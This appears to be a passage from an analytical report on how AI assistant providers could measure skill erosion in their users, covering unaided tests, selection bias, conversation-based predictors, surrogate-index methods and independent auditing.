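The provider could hold the first test at the start of a post-period, when all groups begin to get the same assistant. People who had been waiting for access would have to take the test within days, before using the assistant had time to change what they can do. A second test some weeks later would show whether any gap between the groups lasts. The provider's ordinary records from the post-period would also show whether the experiment changed people's habits, for example if those who used to get hints still ask for explanations when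 full answers are available.

| Experiment | What usage records show | What an unaided test adds |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed access | Whether early access changes later use | The effect on skill of getting this assistant sooner, compared with what people used while waiting |
| Hints or full answers | Which style people use more and rate higher | Which style leaves people more capable alone |
| No random groups, only current users | Trends that could have several causes | How well users work alone now, but not how well they would have worked had they never used AI |

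Sample size would not be a serious obstacle. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a provider needs about 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference, and about 1,600 per group for a 2-point difference. Even if only 2% of those invited took the test, the provider could get 1,600 people per group by inviting 80,000, a tiny fraction of a large assistant's users.

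A bigger problem is that skill may affect who agrees to take the test. Suppose half the full-answers group would score 60 without AI and half would score 40, for a true average of 50. If the stronger half is twice as likely to accept, the average among test-takers is 53.3. If acceptance in the hints group doesn't depend on skill, its average is still 58, so the measured gap shrinks from 8 points to 4.7.

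A provider can study the people who decline to take part better than a university could, because it has their usage records. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, linked 4,076 survey responses to the same users' accounts and compared what people said with automated classifications of their conversations. Invitations can easily miss people. Theirs appeared only on the ChatGPT website, although they were studying a voice feature that OpenAI had first offered only on phones. Usage records can show that heavy users declined more often, but not whether the people who declined had lost more skill. Randomly varying the payment for taking part, as in a deactivation experiment, would help to show whether willingness to take part was related to skill.

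### What chats can reveal about later performance

Supervised tests are expensive, so a provider would like to find warning signs in conversations it already has. The Othello study by Li and colleagues suggests such signs exist. Among the 97 people who finished every game, those who performed better with the assistant tended to perform worse alone (the correlation was −0.31, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one).

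The researchers then classified what people had typed to the assistant.

| What people did more often | Correlation with assisted score | Correlation with unaided score |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the solution | +0.38 | −0.22 |
| Explained their own thinking | −0.05 | +0.36 |

People who explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages finished the unaided games with 1.78 more discs than the group that never had AI. No other group, including those who asked for solutions most often, differed reliably from the group without AI, so the pattern looks more like learning among people who stayed involved than harm to those who didn't. An earlier study by the same team, in which 139 people played Connect Four, also linked explaining one's thinking to better unaided play.

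Session data can be misleading. One participant lost the assisted game badly, with 19 of the 64 discs, and called the assistant unhelpful because it kept suggesting things to think about instead of naming the best move. The same person then tied for the highest unaided score in the study. A provider judging by success and satisfaction would have counted the assisted session as a failure, although Li and colleagues chose this case because it was extreme.

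None of this proves that explaining your thinking improves later play, because people who explain themselves may also pay more attention to the board. The researchers adjusted for signs of skill from before the assistant was available, and the link between explaining and later play remained. But those signs barely predicted unaided scores even in the group without AI, so the adjustment could easily have missed differences in ability. The experiment with reworded messages shows that what a user types affects the assistant's next reply, but it doesn't show an effect on what the user can do later.

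The logic puzzles with paid hints also suggest that assisted scores overstate what people can do without AI. Wu and colleagues found that people who used the simulated AI correctly placed an average of 0.22 more objects per minute than they would without it.

### Predicting slow losses from fast measures

A provider might try to combine such signs into a prediction. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) developed a widely used method for estimating long-term effects from short-term measures. Researchers first use past data to learn how a combination of early results predicts a later one. They then run a short experiment and compare the predicted later results of its two groups. Athey and colleagues applied the method to a job-training programme in California, using employment in the first year and a half to estimate effects over nine years.

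*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. First, the short experiment's groups must be comparable once researchers account for people's starting characteristics. Random assignment ensures this. Second, the early measures must contain all the information about how the treatment affects the later result. Third, the link between the early measures and the later result must be the same in the experiment as in the past data.

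AI can break the last two assumptions at once. Suppose a company studies pupils before AI arrives and finds that exam scores are typically 10 plus three quarters of the homework score. A pupil who gets 72 in homework should then get 64 in the exam. Pupils start using AI, and their scores change by the same percentages as in the Chinese county. The pupil's homework score rises by 18% to 85, so the formula predicts 74 in the exam, but the actual exam score falls by 20% to 51.

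The formula fails because AI affects exam results through lost practice, which homework scores no longer reflect. The link between homework scores and exam results has also changed, and it reversed among some AI users in the county.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a related failure, the surrogate paradox, in which a change increases short-term engagement but reduces long-term retention. Skill erosion could be harder for a provider to notice, because engagement and retention might both rise while users' performance without AI fell.

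The standard method also suits a one-time treatment, such as a training course, better than an assistant that people keep using after the experiment. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) offers a way to handle continuing treatments by linking predictions from one period to the next, but this still requires early measures that track users' skills. Sigerson and colleagues add that confidence intervals for predictions based on ordinary usage data are often misleadingly narrow, because they don't account for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

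A provider could look for better early measures. The Decoder reports that the study of the Chinese county recommends tracking how long homework takes instead of what grade it gets. But a provider can measure only the time a pupil spends in the chat, so it would miss any work done on paper first.

The share of messages in which people explain their thinking is more promising, though a company could easily spoil this measure by trying to raise it. If the assistant prompted everyone to state an idea first, many people might type a quick guess and wait for the answer. Li and colleagues classified messages such as "Is a7 good?", which contain a guess, as thinking aloud, but found that they often drew a direct answer, much as plain requests did.

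To find out whether any such measure still works, the provider would have to compare the measure's predictions with the results of unaided tests, and repeat the comparison when the assistant changed substantially. Early measures can reduce the number of tests a provider needs, but they can't replace them all.

### What the provider's data leave out

No single company has all the necessary information. A provider's records don't show how people performed before AI, or how people who avoid AI perform now. They don't include conversations with rival assistants, so a user who seems to be using AI less may have switched to a rival. They also don't show whether a colleague still answers the user's questions.

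Schools and employers have some of this information but, as in the Chinese county, no reliable record of when people started using AI. A provider has accurate dates for its own assistant. With people's consent, researchers could link the two sets of records. They could also ask people to share their records from every assistant they use, as some participants in the two-week ChatGPT trial did for one assistant. Those records would show switching between rival assistants, but only among people willing to share them.

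Researchers can do all of this without a provider's help, but they can't randomly vary how an assistant answers its users. Only the provider can do that, and it may not want to.

### Incentives and independent audit

Long experiments sometimes show that treating users better also benefits the company. Sigerson and colleagues cite a test in which YouTube gave less prominence to videos it classed as "trashy". Viewing time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the group without the change. YouTube could detect this benefit in its own viewing figures because users eventually responded by watching more.

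Skill erosion may not correct itself in this way. Someone who can no longer manage without the assistant is less likely to leave, so a company that measured only retention could run an experiment for years and conclude that the more harmful version was better. A provider that switches to hints also risks losing users to a competitor that gives answers. Providers do have some incentive to protect users' skills, because schools and employers that buy assistants may want evidence that pupils and staff are still learning.

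Providers sometimes publish unflattering results. Anthropic's researchers reported that AI users learned less about a programming library, and OpenAI reported that study mode had no clear benefit in neuroscience. Outsiders can't know how many other studies remain unpublished, so they can't tell whether the published ones are typical.

An independent auditor could make sure the company registers its experiments in advance and publishes the results. It would check the random assignment, count everyone who left and hold the test scores itself. If it saw only the final averages, it couldn't tell whether the company had dropped users with inconvenient scores or picked the most favorable of several tests.

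The auditor wouldn't need to read private conversations. Phang et al. used automated classifiers to sort more than three million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them, and kept only the resulting categories. An auditor could likewise have its own classifier run inside the company. Phang et al. and Sharma et al. have published the instructions for their classifiers, so other researchers can try the methods on conversations they have permission to use, but they would need access to the companies' data to check the original findings.
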